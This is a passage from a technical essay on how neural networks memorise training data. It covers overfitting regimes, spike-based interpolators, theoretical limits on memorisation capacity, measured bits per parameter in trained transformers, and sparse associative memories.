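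Researchers call such overfitting tempered, meaning that the extra error is limited by the amount of noise and vanishes with it. Overfitting is benign if the extra error tends to zero as N grows, even though the labels stay noisy. It is catastrophic if a substantial error remains however little noise there is. In *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025) show that one per-example method can produce all three kinds. The method takes a weighted vote of the training labels, giving each example weight 1/distance^β. This weight is infinite at the example itself, so the method fits every training label for any positive β.

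In d dimensions, the distance to the i-th nearest example grows roughly as i^(1/d), so its vote has a weight of about i^(−β/d). If β is larger than d, a few nearest neighbours determine the prediction and the overfitting is tempered. If β is smaller than d, distant examples can outweigh nearby ones, and the overfitting can be catastrophic. At β = d, the weights are about 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With a million examples, the nearest has only 7% of the total weight and the nearest 10,000 together have 68%. The overfitting is benign in this case because no single wrong label has much influence and most of the weight is still on nearby examples.

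In one experiment, Barzilai and colleagues put 10% of the data in a separate interval with its own label. The error soon rose to 10% at every noise level when the exponent was below d, because the method gave the whole interval the majority label. When the exponent was above d, the error rose gradually and depended on the noise. In this experiment, it was therefore safer for the response to be somewhat too local than too broad.

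Some networks that nobody designed as lookup tables also follow these rules. *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (2022) proves that infinitely wide and deep networks trained by gradient descent implement one of three classifiers, depending on the activation function: a majority vote over the whole training set, the nearest-neighbour rule, or a distance-weighted vote. The majority vote gives every new input the same answer, as the silent table does.

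### Smooth predictors with spikes

Wide units spread the effect of a wrong label to predictions at other inputs. If someone records the middle label of the five points as 4 instead of 10, the network with s = 1 fits the 4 exactly, but its prediction at 2.5 falls from 9.75 to 5.89 and its prediction at 1.5 rises from 7.72 to 9.20. If we instead keep the original network and add one very narrow unit at x = 3 with an output weight of −6, the result also fits all five recorded labels, but the predictions at 1.5 and 2.5 stay at 7.72 and 9.75.

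The difficulty is finding the right curve without knowing which labels are wrong. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, solve this by giving each example a response with two parts, a smooth kernel and a narrow spike of height ρ. If the spikes are narrow enough, each one is zero at all the other examples, so the spikes alone form a one-hot code. Write S for the N × N matrix of smooth responses between training examples and I for the identity matrix. The output weights then solve

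(S + ρI)a = y.

For almost every new input, the spikes add nothing and the prediction is the smooth part alone. This part is identical to kernel ridge regression, a standard method that smooths over noise instead of fitting every label. At training example i, the spike adds ρaᵢ, which is exactly the recorded label minus the smooth prediction.

Haas and colleagues proved that the extra error of this method tends to zero as N grows, in any fixed number of dimensions d and for a large class of data distributions. The spike height ρ must shrink, but slowly enough that Nρ⁴ still grows without limit. The spikes must be narrower than about N^(−2/d), which is roughly the distance between the two closest examples when the data are spread evenly.

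Neither the spikes nor the smooth part is enough alone. A predictor made only of spikes falls to zero between the examples. A smooth predictor that fits noisy labels deviates from the truth in a region around each example. Each region contains about 1/N of the data distribution and there are about N of them, so the total error doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Haas and colleagues proved this for functions that overfit without being much less smooth than the smoothest exact fit. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) extends the result for exact fits to a broader range of smoothness measures.

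High-dimensional data make the problem easier. The survey *Deep learning* (2021), by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, points out that for N examples in d dimensions, typical distances between examples scale at least as N^(−1/d). For a million examples, this factor is 0.001 in two dimensions but 0.99 in 1,000 dimensions, so a correction can fade gradually and still end before the next example.

Haas and colleagues also tested the idea by training a network with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points on a circle. They added a small, fast wave to the ReLU, with a height of about 0.014. The ordinary ReLU network fitted the noise with a smooth curve and predicted badly, while the modified network fitted the same labels with sharp spikes and came close to the best possible test error. The spikes came from the waves of many hidden units, which added up at the training points and cancelled between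 them, rather than from dedicated neurons. Replacing the modified activation function with a plain ReLU after training removed the spikes and left the smooth part.

A literal lookup table can do equally well if another rule handles inputs that aren't in the table. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, builds a "memorize-and-smooth" learner that returns the stored label for a training input. For any other input, it takes a majority vote among the training examples that match it on the one informative feature, which the learner is given in advance. On 4,096 examples with 15% wrong labels, its error was 0.001 above the best possible, compared with 0.125 for the nearest-neighbour rule, which fitted the same labels. Nikolaou proves that any learner that fits all the labels stores the same amount of label noise. The two learners differ in how much of that noise affects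 their predictions on new inputs.

### The "Deep lifts" result

In these examples, someone designed the predictor to confine the noise. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, ask whether a network can predict well after fitting corrupted labels if nothing steers it towards a good solution. They draw one setting of the weights uniformly at random from all those with which a large ReLU network fits every training label to within a tolerance τ.

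The large network has width W and depth L. The main assumption is that a much smaller network, of width w and depth ℓ, approximates the true function to within τ/2 everywhere. An adversary who has seen the inputs may then change up to E of the N labels, each by a bounded amount. The inputs are independent draws from a bounded region, and their first coordinate must not be too concentrated in any short interval. The large network must be at least as deep as the small one and have about 4E/L units of extra width. The range of allowed weights must also grow with N.

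Under these conditions, with high probability, the random network is wrong by more than τ on at most a fraction

Wℓ(wL + E) / N

of new inputs, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The width W can stay fixed as E grows if the depth L grows in proportion to E, which leaves room for the corrections. The bound then tends to zero if E grows more slowly than N, by enough to outweigh the logarithmic factors. If a fixed fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound has a floor of about Wℓε, which resembles tempered overfitting. This is a weak guarantee for wide networks. With W = 100 and 1% of labels corrupted, the floor is already at least 1, so the bound allows the network to be wrong everywhere.

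The proof needs one modest-sized network that fits all the labels, including the corrupted ones, and still predicts well. Madhow and Wang build it by adding corrections to the small network. For each corrupted example, four ReLUs take the first input coordinate and form a flat-topped bump. The bump adds the missing amount in a tiny interval around the example and is zero outside a slightly larger one. They spread the corrections over the layers, with about E/L in each.

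These intervals are very short because no other example may fall inside them. Suppose the first coordinate is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 10,000 of a million examples have corrupted labels. For the bumps to miss all other examples with a probability of at least 97.5%, the construction makes each bump about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ wide. Together, the bumps change the function on at most a fraction 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of new inputs. Bumps this narrow need very large weights, around 10¹⁴ for a correction of size 1. Such weights have little effect on the bound, because it depends only on the logarithm of the largest allowed weight.

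A large network can imitate this corrected network with a vast number of weight settings, because its spare units can stay switched off and the weights that multiply their zero outputs can then take any value. A setting that predicts badly can match all the uncorrupted labels only by chance, which becomes exponentially less likely as N grows. With enough data, settings that predict well therefore take up nearly all of the volume from which the network is randomly drawn.

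The bumps appear only in the proof, and Madhow and Wang do not expect the randomly drawn network to contain them. Drawing a network at random is also not a practical way to train one. They call this the main limitation of their work, but they chose the method to separate the effect of the architecture from that of training.

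## How many neurons, parameters and bits memorisation needs

A network of template units stores a full copy of every training example. If each input consists of d numbers and the network has C outputs, one per class, each unit needs d input weights and C output weights. The whole network therefore has

N(d + C)

weights, plus N biases. Other networks can fit the same labels with far fewer units and weights.

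### The cost of template units

MNIST is a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and belongs to one of 10 classes, so a template network for MNIST has 60,000 × 794 ≈ 48 million weights, which take up about 190 megabytes in 32-bit format. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. At the usual 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, each photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, so the template network has 1.28 million × 151,528 ≈ 194 billion weights. ImageNet has only 21 times as many examples as MNIST, but its template network is about 4,000 times larger because each example is also 192 times larger.

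A standard implementation compares the input with every template, so one ImageNet prediction takes about 193 billion multiplications, almost all for units that turn out to be inactive. A search method that finds the closest template without checking them all would avoid most of this work, but the network would still have to store all the weights.

Dedicated units can take the output of earlier layers as input instead of the pixels. Suppose those layers reduce each photograph to 2,048 numbers, with a different set for each photograph. A later layer with one unit per photograph still has 1.28 million units, and it needs 1.28 million × 3,048 ≈ 3.9 billion weights.

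Large language models have far too few neurons to give each training example its own. Most of their neurons are in multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which are hidden layers that the model applies at every token. Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 of these layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in total. Its training data contained 15 trillion tokens, according to *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025). That is 1.8 billion sequences of 8,192 tokens, the longest input the model accepts, or about 4,000 sequences per neuron.

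Each of these neurons has 12,288 weights, made up of two sets of 4,096 input weights and one set of 4,096 output weights. A dedicated neuron for every sequence would therefore require about 22 trillion weights, compared with 8 billion in the whole model. Even then, the neurons could not reproduce the sequences, because each one adds a multiple of the same list of numbers to the model's internal state every time it fires. On its own, a neuron can therefore supply one token of a continuation but not thousands.

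Morris and colleagues also trained models with the design of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in total. One of their training sets had 18.9 million text sequences, about 61 per neuron. A simple test that used only the model's loss on a sequence still distinguished training sequences from others, with a score of 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model had therefore stored something about most of its examples, despite having far too few neurons to give each one its own.

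### The fewest units and parameters that can suffice

Theorems on memorisation capacity give different minimum network sizes, depending on what they assume about the inputs.

*An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks* (Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) attributes one of the oldest results to Baum in 1988. Baum proved that a single hidden layer of N/d threshold units, rounded up, can fit any two-valued labels on N inputs of dimension d if the inputs are in general position, which means that no flat boundary passes through more than d of them. A threshold unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise.

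In d dimensions, a flat boundary can pass through any d points. We can therefore take d examples with the same label, put a boundary through them and thicken it into a slab that contains no other example. Two threshold units, one for each face of the slab, detect whether an input lies inside it. At most N/2 examples have the rarer of the two labels, so about N/(2d) slabs, which use about N/d units, are enough.

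For ImageNet's N and d, this gives 9 units instead of 1.28 million. The 9 units have about 1.35 million input weights in total, roughly one per example. A slab uses its d weights to satisfy d conditions, one for each example it must pass through, whereas a template unit uses all d weights to isolate one example. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) note, when reviewing earlier results in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, that the same idea works for ReLU networks and labels of any value, with about 4N/d units.

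Real inputs are often not in general position. In MNIST, some pixels near the edge are black in every image, so all 60,000 images lie in one hyperplane. As long as the inputs are distinct, a threshold network with one hidden layer can still fit any labels with N − 1 units and (N − 1)d weights, about as many weights as a template network has. The ReLU network with one shared direction needs only 2N + d weights.

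Without further assumptions, the number of parameters cannot fall much below N. Sontag proved in 1997 that a network with fewer than about N/2 parameters fails on some set of N inputs, with any of the usual activation functions. The network can have far fewer units than parameters, because two layers of √N units have N connections between them. Dirksen and colleagues describe a result by Yun and others that uses such layers to fit any labels with about √N units and d√N + N parameters. For a million examples, this means a few thousand units.

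Sontag's limit applies to networks that must be able to memorise every dataset, including those with extremely close inputs. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters*, exclude such datasets by limiting Δ, the largest distance between two inputs divided by the smallest. They prove that about N^(2/3) parameters are then enough. The number of extra parameters grows only with log₂ Δ, which is small for digital images. Two different images differ by at least one brightness step, and two colour images of 224 × 224 pixels are at most 255 × √150,528 ≈ 99,000 steps apart, so log₂ Δ is below 17.

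Park and colleagues calculate that 0.7 million parameters suffice for a million ImageNet photographs with 1,000 classes. This is much more than N^(2/3) = 10,000, because the simple formula leaves out constants and the weights applied to the input. For 15.8 million labelled boxes in Open Images, their figure is 4.5 million parameters. Such networks must get deeper as N grows, because a ReLU network with a fixed number of layers needs at least about N/log N parameters. They can still be very narrow, with only three units per layer.

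Vardi and colleagues reduced the number of parameters to about √N, which is the minimum up to logarithmic factors. Their network is 12 units wide and about √N layers deep. It packs many labels into the digits of a single weight. Take the four people from the room-number table, and suppose that their names have the projections 1, 3, 5 and 7. The network stores the projections as the number 1357 and the rooms as 7294. When the input is Cleo, whose projection is 5, successive layers split off one digit of each number at a time: 1 and 7, then 3 and 2, then 5 and 9. The third projection matches the input, so the network outputs room 9. (The actual construction uses binary digits.)

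Reading one number that contained the whole dataset would take about N layers. Vardi and colleagues therefore divide the examples into about √N groups of about √N examples and encode each group in two long numbers. The first part of the network uses about √N parameters to select the two numbers for the input's group. The second part reads them using about √N layers, which all the groups share.

The network does not have to be so deep and narrow. Yang and Yang proved in March 2026 that networks of many different widths W and depths L can memorise N inputs with C classes if

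W²L² log W ≈ N(log(1/δ) + log C),

up to a constant factor. Here δ is the smallest distance between two inputs, which all lie in a ball of radius 1, and the input dimension is fixed. If 1/δ and C grow no faster than a power of N, width times depth is about √N up to logarithmic factors. The network has about W²L weights, or N/L. For a million examples, leaving out constants and logarithms, some of the options are:

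| Depth L | Width W | Units, W × L | Parameters, W² × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Greater depth reduces the number of parameters but not the number of units, which is the same in each case. Yang and Yang's lower bounds show that no network can do much better when the smallest distance is of this kind.

If some inputs are so close together that log(1/δ) is of order N, the saving disappears and the network again needs order N parameters. It also needs at least N parameters if the labels can be any real numbers, however far apart the inputs are. Fitting N arbitrary real labels imposes N independent conditions, and a network with fewer than N parameters cannot satisfy them for every choice of labels.

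### Why fewer parameters still hold as many bits

Any memorising network has to store at least the information in the labels. N labels with C possible values can form C^N different tables. If a network has P weights of B bits each, it has at most 2^(PB) settings, and each setting produces only one table. To be able to store every table, it needs

PB ≥ N log₂ C.

For two-valued labels, this is N bits. Rajput and colleagues point out that the limit applies to any model, not only neural networks.

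The √N construction satisfies this inequality by using longer weights. For a million random directions in 1,000 dimensions, it forms about 4,500 groups of 224 examples. Each projection takes about 49 bits, so the number that holds one group's projections needs about 11,000 bits, compared with 16 or 32 in standard formats.

Vardi and colleagues proved that a network that memorises N examples with fewer parameters needs more bits for each parameter. For any ε between 0 and 1/2, a network with N^(1−ε) parameters needs about N^ε bits per parameter, and this is also enough, up to logarithmic factors. A million two-valued labels could take a million parameters of 1 bit, 32,000 of 32 bits or 1,000 of 1,000 bits, each about a million bits in total. Even longer weights would not reduce the number of parameters much below 1,000, because a ReLU network needs about √N parameters even with unlimited precision.

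A network with 16-bit weights needs at least 1.28 million × log₂ 1,000 / 16 ≈ 800,000 parameters to memorise arbitrary labels for ImageNet, whatever its architecture. Park and colleagues calculate 0.7 million parameters for a million photographs, and each of these would have to store at least 14 bits on average.

A template network is wasteful by the same measure. It has about 15,000 weights for each of the 12.8 million bits in ImageNet's labels, and about 240 weights per bit for MNIST. Nearly all of the ImageNet network's storage holds copies of the photographs, although the task only requires telling them apart.

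These limits are for arbitrary labels, but real labels usually follow largely from the inputs. In their earlier work, Dirksen and colleagues cover each of two classes with balls, which can be large in the interior of a class but must be small near the other class. The size of their network grows linearly with the number of balls in one class and only logarithmically with the number in the other. The number of examples does not appear in the bound. If the labels are random, however, a ball may hold only one example, and the network again needs about one unit per example in the smaller class. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen, 2026) extends the method to image networks whose output does not change when the image shifts. For these networks, shifted copies of one image count as a single example.

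### How many bits trained networks store

Training does not necessarily find the best possible weights, so the capacity of trained networks has to be measured experimentally. Morris and colleagues measured it using data with no patterns to generalise from. Each example was a sequence of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, for a million steps on datasets of different sizes.

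A trained model assigns a probability p to each sequence, and a compression program can use the model to encode the sequence in −log₂ p bits. If the model has learned nothing, p is 2⁻⁷⁰⁴ and the code is 704 bits long. If the model has memorised the sequence perfectly, p is close to 1 and the code needs almost no bits. The amount memorised is the difference between 704 bits and the length of the code, which is 704 + log₂ p bits. For example, a model that reduces the code to 200 bits has memorised 504 bits.

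Morris and colleagues added up these differences over the whole dataset. As they increased the number of sequences, the total grew and then levelled off, and they took its highest value as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters and 8,192 MLP neurons had a capacity of 25.1 million bits. That is enough for about 35,700 complete sequences of 64 tokens, or more than four for every neuron. Across models of different sizes, the capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

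Switching these models from 16-bit to 32-bit weights raised their average capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The theoretical constructions save parameters by storing information in extra digits of each weight, but the trained models stored little in them.

An earlier estimate, for factual knowledge, is lower, at about 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this by training models on controlled sets of facts in the form (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). The figure stayed the same when they stored each weight in 8 bits. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

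In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (May 2026), Song and Ye reported only 0.785 bits per parameter. They trained two-layer transformers on four-token inputs, each with one random label. With 115 possible labels, an example carries log₂ 115 ≈ 6.8 bits. They counted memorised bits using Morris and colleagues' formula but applied it only to the label.

These figures differ partly because the models were trained for different lengths of time. Allen-Zhu and Li found 2 bits per parameter when the model saw each fact 1,000 times but only 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) used random sequences of 64 tokens to measure the capacity of a model with 2.2 million parameters. It was 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, and it was still rising slowly.

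The type of data probably matters too. Once the model has identified a random sequence from its first few tokens, it can predict all the rest. In Song and Ye's task, it has to identify a new input for every label of about 7 bits. But their networks and training also differed from those of Morris and colleagues, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the effect of the data.

Capacity also depends on where the parameters are in the network. Tan and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model while its original weights stay fixed. With about 37,000 parameters each, an adapter on the MLP layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter, one on the attention layers (which combine information from different tokens) stored 2.03, and one on both stored 2.99. An adapter on a model with random fixed weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. Adding a single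 trainable number that scaled the model's outputs raised this to 3.23, because the fixed model could not otherwise make confident predictions.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, question whether the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. They argue that earlier studies found proportional growth because their training was short and their tuning limited. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts, repeating each up to 40,000 times, and searched for the smallest width at which the model got every fact right. This width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts, N, as N rose from 45 to 49,920. The number of weights inside the transformer layer grows with the square of the width, so it grew only as about (log N)².

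This count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate trained list of numbers for every entity and relation. In these experiments, the table grew with the number of facts. For large N, the information in N independent facts cannot fit into (log N)² weights of fixed precision, so most of it must be in the table. The experiments show that the rest of the network can be very small, but the whole model still needs enough bits to store all N facts.

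In training experiments, adding layers increased memorisation much less than the theorems allow. At a fixed width, the constructions by Vardi and colleagues and by Yang and Yang let the number of examples grow roughly with the square of the depth, if each weight can use more bits. If the number of bits per weight is fixed, the number of examples can grow at most roughly in proportion to the depth. Basareh and colleagues found slower growth than either when they trained transformers of width 8 with a fixed budget. Their results are compatible with the number of facts growing as the depth to the power of 0.65, in which case doubling the number of layers would increase the number of facts by 57%.

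The table below compares several ways of storing arbitrary labels for the two image datasets. The estimate for trained networks uses Song and Ye's figure, because their task also has one label per input. It is only a rough guide, since images are very different from their four-token inputs.

| Method | Parameters for MNIST | Parameters for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Template units | 48 million | 194 billion |
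| Trained network, 0.785 bits per parameter | 250,000 | 16 million |
| N units along one shared direction | 121,000 | 2.7 million |
| Lower limit with 16-bit weights | 12,500 | 800,000 |

The shared-direction construction uses as many units as the template network and fewer parameters than the estimate for a trained network, but it needs much higher numerical precision.

The gap is similar for facts in language models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that the founding year of an institution carries about 9 bits, given the plausible range of years. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the year takes four or five parameters, whereas a dedicated neuron in Llama 3 8B would use 12,288. Li also tested 93 open-weight models on obscure facts and found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token,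 the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token, as one would expect if storage limits factual recall.

Capacity measured on random data is an upper estimate of the space a useful model has for individual examples. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the capacity available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters, because training methods discourage pure memorisation and structured knowledge takes up most of the space. Even the full capacity would be far too small for the largest datasets. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3 8B could hold 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens of its training data. No other way of encoding the examples would make them all fit either, so the model has to rely mostly on what they have in common.

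### When N units are affordable

An ordinary network can easily have more neurons than a small dataset has examples. One of Song and Ye's tasks, division modulo 113, has 6,328 training examples. Their widest models have two layers of 4,000 MLP neurons, enough to give every example its own neuron with almost 1,700 left over. Memorising MNIST this way would need a much wider layer than usual, but the layer's 48 million weights are few by current standards.

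Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, also often uses few enough examples to give each one its own neuron. In Llama 3 8B, a thousand dedicated neurons would have 12 million weights, or 0.15% of the model. That is enough for a thousand examples if each requires only one new token, such as a class label. If each answer has 100 tokens and every token needs its own neuron, the total rises to 1.2 billion weights, or 15% of the model.

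Trained adapters need far fewer parameters. Tan and colleagues attached an adapter with 550,000 parameters to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, and trained it on 800 random sequences of 64 tokens. The adapter stored 98% of the information in the sequences, using about 11 parameters per token. A single neuron in this model has more than 2,000 weights, so the adapter cannot have worked by adding a separate neuron for each token.

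Dedicated units can also be practical for a large dataset if only a few examples need them. Suppose a network has learned a rule that predicts the labels of 99% of the ImageNet photographs, and the other 12,800 have unusual or incorrect labels. If a later layer represents each photograph by 2,048 numbers, a corrective unit for one exception needs 2,048 incoming weights and 1,000 outgoing weights, one per class. Correcting all the exceptions takes 12,800 × 3,048 ≈ 39 million weights, a hundredth of the number needed to give every photograph its own unit.

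Networks can store such exceptions while they learn a task. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in some of the records they used to fine-tune an adapter. With ordinary supervised training, the adapter stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of the information in eight-digit ones. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers it produces itself, the adapter stored none, because the model rarely or never produced a secret by chance. These measurements do not show whether any secret had its own neuron, but giving each one a dedicated neuron would have added little to the network's size. The number of neurons needed for such a scheme depends on the number of exceptions, so it stays the same if the dataset grows and the new examples all follow the rule.

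## Letting examples share neurons

A layer can have far fewer units than examples if each example activates a combination of k units instead of one unit of its own. A layer of m units has "m choose k" such combinations. For k = 2 this is m(m − 1)/2, so 1,415 units form 1,000,405 pairs, enough for each of a million examples to have its own pair.

Every unit then serves many examples. N examples with k active units each produce kN activations, so the average load is kN/m examples per unit:

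| Active units, k | Units needed for a million different codes | Average load per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,415 | 1,413 |
| 3 | 183 | 16,393 |
| 11 | 23 | 478,261 |

The forum commenter who compared a layer with one active neuron to a key-value map suggested a smaller first step: two active neurons per example and half as many neurons as examples. The commenter said each neuron would then respond to exactly two examples, but the load formula gives 2N/(N/2) = 4. With two active neurons per example, a load of two requires as many neurons as examples, no fewer than with one neuron per example.

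When examples share units, their codes are no longer orthogonal. Two pairs with one unit in common have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and if every pair of 1,415 units serves as a code, each code shares a unit with 2,826 others. Assigning a particular pair to each example would also require memorisation. It is easier to use random codes, because units with random weights and a high threshold, like Vershynin's, can give distinct inputs distinct sparse codes without storing anything about the inputs.

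### Why answers cost more than codes

The output layer still has to turn each code into the right label. Take the four units from the room-number table, use all six pairs, and add two people, Eve and Finn:

| Person | Active units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 and 2 | v₁ + v₂ |
| Ben | 1 and 3 | v₁ + v₃ |
| Cleo | 1 and 4 | v₁ + v₄ |
| Dov | 2 and 3 | v₂ + v₃ |
| Eve | 2 and 4 | v₂ + v₄ |
| Finn | 3 and 4 | v₃ + v₄ |

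Whatever the weights are, Ada's and Finn's outputs add up to v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄, as do Ben's and Eve's, and Cleo's and Dov's. If Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dov keep rooms 7, 2, 9 and 4, Cleo's and Dov's outputs add up to 13. The other two pairs must also add up to 13, so the network must output 11 for Eve and 6 for Finn. If either of them lives in a different room, no output weights get all six people right. An output bias doesn't help, because it raises all three sums by the same amount.

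The outputs Hv are a weighted sum of the m columns of the activation matrix H, so they can vary in at most m independent ways. A linear readout from m fixed units can therefore fit at most m arbitrary real labels, or m + 1 with a bias, however many different codes the units can form. If each label is a list of numbers, the limit applies to each number separately.

Two-valued labels are easier, because the output only has to be on the correct side of a threshold. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many of the 2^N ways of labelling N examples a single threshold unit can produce. The lecture note *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives an approximation for the fraction, which for m weights is

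½ [1 + erf(m√(2/N) − √(N/2))].

The error function, erf, rises from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero, so the fraction is one half when N = 2m. The fraction falls steeply around this point. With 1,415 weights, the readout can fit 99% of all possible labellings for 2,700 examples, 50% for 2,830 and about 1% for 2,950.

Cover's count assumes that the codes are in general position, and any other arrangement allows fewer labellings. Pair codes are not in general position. In the table above, no weights can put Ada and Finn above a threshold and Ben and Eve below it, because Ada's and Finn's outputs always add up to the same total as Ben's and Eve's.

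So 1,415 units can tell a million examples apart, but one output can store arbitrary yes-or-no answers for fewer than 3,000 of them. Twenty binary digits are enough to give each of a million examples its own number. A million arbitrary yes-or-no answers contain a million bits, so 1,415 output weights would have to hold about 700 bits each.

These limits apply when the codes are fixed without regard to the labels. A network can fit more examples if it adapts the codes to the labels, which puts part of the answers into the input weights. The slab networks that need only 9 units for ImageNet work this way. A smaller case comes from *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, which describes networks trained on a random table of bits. The input is a row and a column, and the output is the bit in that cell. One of the tables is:

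| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two ReLUs can store the table. The first has a weight of 1 for rows 1 and 3 and for columns 1 and 3, and a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 at the four corners and 0 elsewhere. The second has a weight of 1 for rows 1 and 2 and for column 2, with the same bias, so it outputs 1 in the top two cells of the middle column and 0 elsewhere. Adding the two outputs gives the whole table. Using a separate neuron for each cell that contains a 1 would take six neurons.

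The four corners have the same code here, which is harmless because they have the same label. The saving depends on finding such rectangles of ones, so tables where these are harder to find need more units. The trained networks found messier solutions, spread across all their neurons. They stored about 2 bits per parameter, compared with 1.58 for the best hand-built design in the post.

### Sparse associative memory

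An associative memory stores patterns of activity and restores a whole pattern from a part of it. The answer is then itself a sparse code, and this makes sharing much more effective. In a model that Willshaw and others introduced in 1969, the connection between two units is 1 if at least one stored pattern activates both, and 0 otherwise. Suppose six units store three patterns: A activates units 1, 2 and 3; B activates 3, 4 and 5; and C activates 1, 5 and 6. The connections are:

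| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Unit 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

Recalling a pattern starts with switching on some of its units and counting each remaining unit's connections to them. If units 1 and 2 are on, unit 3 has two connections to them, units 5 and 6 have one each, and unit 4 has none. With a threshold of two, only unit 3 switches on, which completes pattern A.

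Starting from units 1 and 3 gives an error. Unit 2 is connected to both, as it should be, but so is unit 5, because pattern C connected it to unit 1 and pattern B connected it to unit 3. This interference between stored patterns limits how many the memory can hold.

A network of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs of units, and a random pattern with 10 active units connects 45 of them. Because patterns sometimes share pairs, it takes about 0.69 × 499,500/45 ≈ 7,700 patterns to connect half of the pairs. A unit outside a pattern wrongly joins it if it is connected to all 10 active units. When half of the pairs are connected, the probability of this is roughly (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, so on average about one of the 990 other units joins by mistake. With 4,000 patterns, four times as many as 1,000 dedicated units could hold, only 30% of the pairs are connected and about 1% of the patterns gain a wrong unit.

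For other sizes, each pattern connects about (k/m)² of all pairs, so the memory is half full after about 0.69(m/k)² patterns. A smaller k leaves room for more patterns, but if k is below about log₂ m, (1/2)^k is larger than 1/m and several wrong units join each pattern. With k near log₂ m, the capacity grows roughly as (m/log m)², so doubling the number of units almost quadruples it.

Cover's limit of 2m examples doesn't rule this out, even though each unit is also an output that takes input from all the others, because the limit is for labels that are 0 and 1 equally often. With 10 of 1,000 units active, a unit's correct state is 0 in 99% of the patterns, and a label this predictable contains only 0.08 bits. The same number of weights can therefore fit many more such labels. *A Theory of Capacity and Sparse Neural Encoding* (2021) proves more generally that making the target patterns sparser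 increases the number of associations that a map into them can store.

Löwe and Vermet (2026) extend the Willshaw model from pairs to groups of n units in *On Associative Neural Networks for Sparse Patterns with Large Capacities*. Each group has its own weight, which is 1 if some stored pattern activates the whole group. They prove that for patterns with about ln m active units, the capacity is at least of order (m/log m)^n. This guarantees that any given pattern is very likely to be stable, meaning the network leaves it unchanged. The result does not cover the stability of all patterns at once or the repair of incomplete ones.

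Using groups of three greatly increases capacity. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) calculates that such a memory with 1,000 units, 10 of them active in each pattern, can store and accurately recall about 960,000 random patterns. The calculation is the same as for pairs. There are 166 million groups of three and each pattern sets 120 of their weights, so half are set after 0.69 × 166 million/120 patterns. Recall is still accurate then because a wrong unit would be activated only if 45 particular weights were all 1, one for each pair of active units.

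Sharing neurons saves units but not storage. The associative memory has 166 million binary weights, or 173 per pattern. A plain list of each pattern's 10 active units takes only 100 bits, since 10 bits are enough to number 1,000 units. The advantage of the associative memory is that it can find a pattern from part of it without searching a list.

Löwe and Vermet also analyse a design by Gripon and Berrou that divides the units into blocks and activates exactly one unit in each, so every block has a small one-hot code. The number of possible patterns is a poor guide to capacity. With 1,000 blocks of 7 units, there are 7¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, but the proven capacity with groups of three is of order 7³ = 343.

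### Sixty thousand images and 50 hidden units

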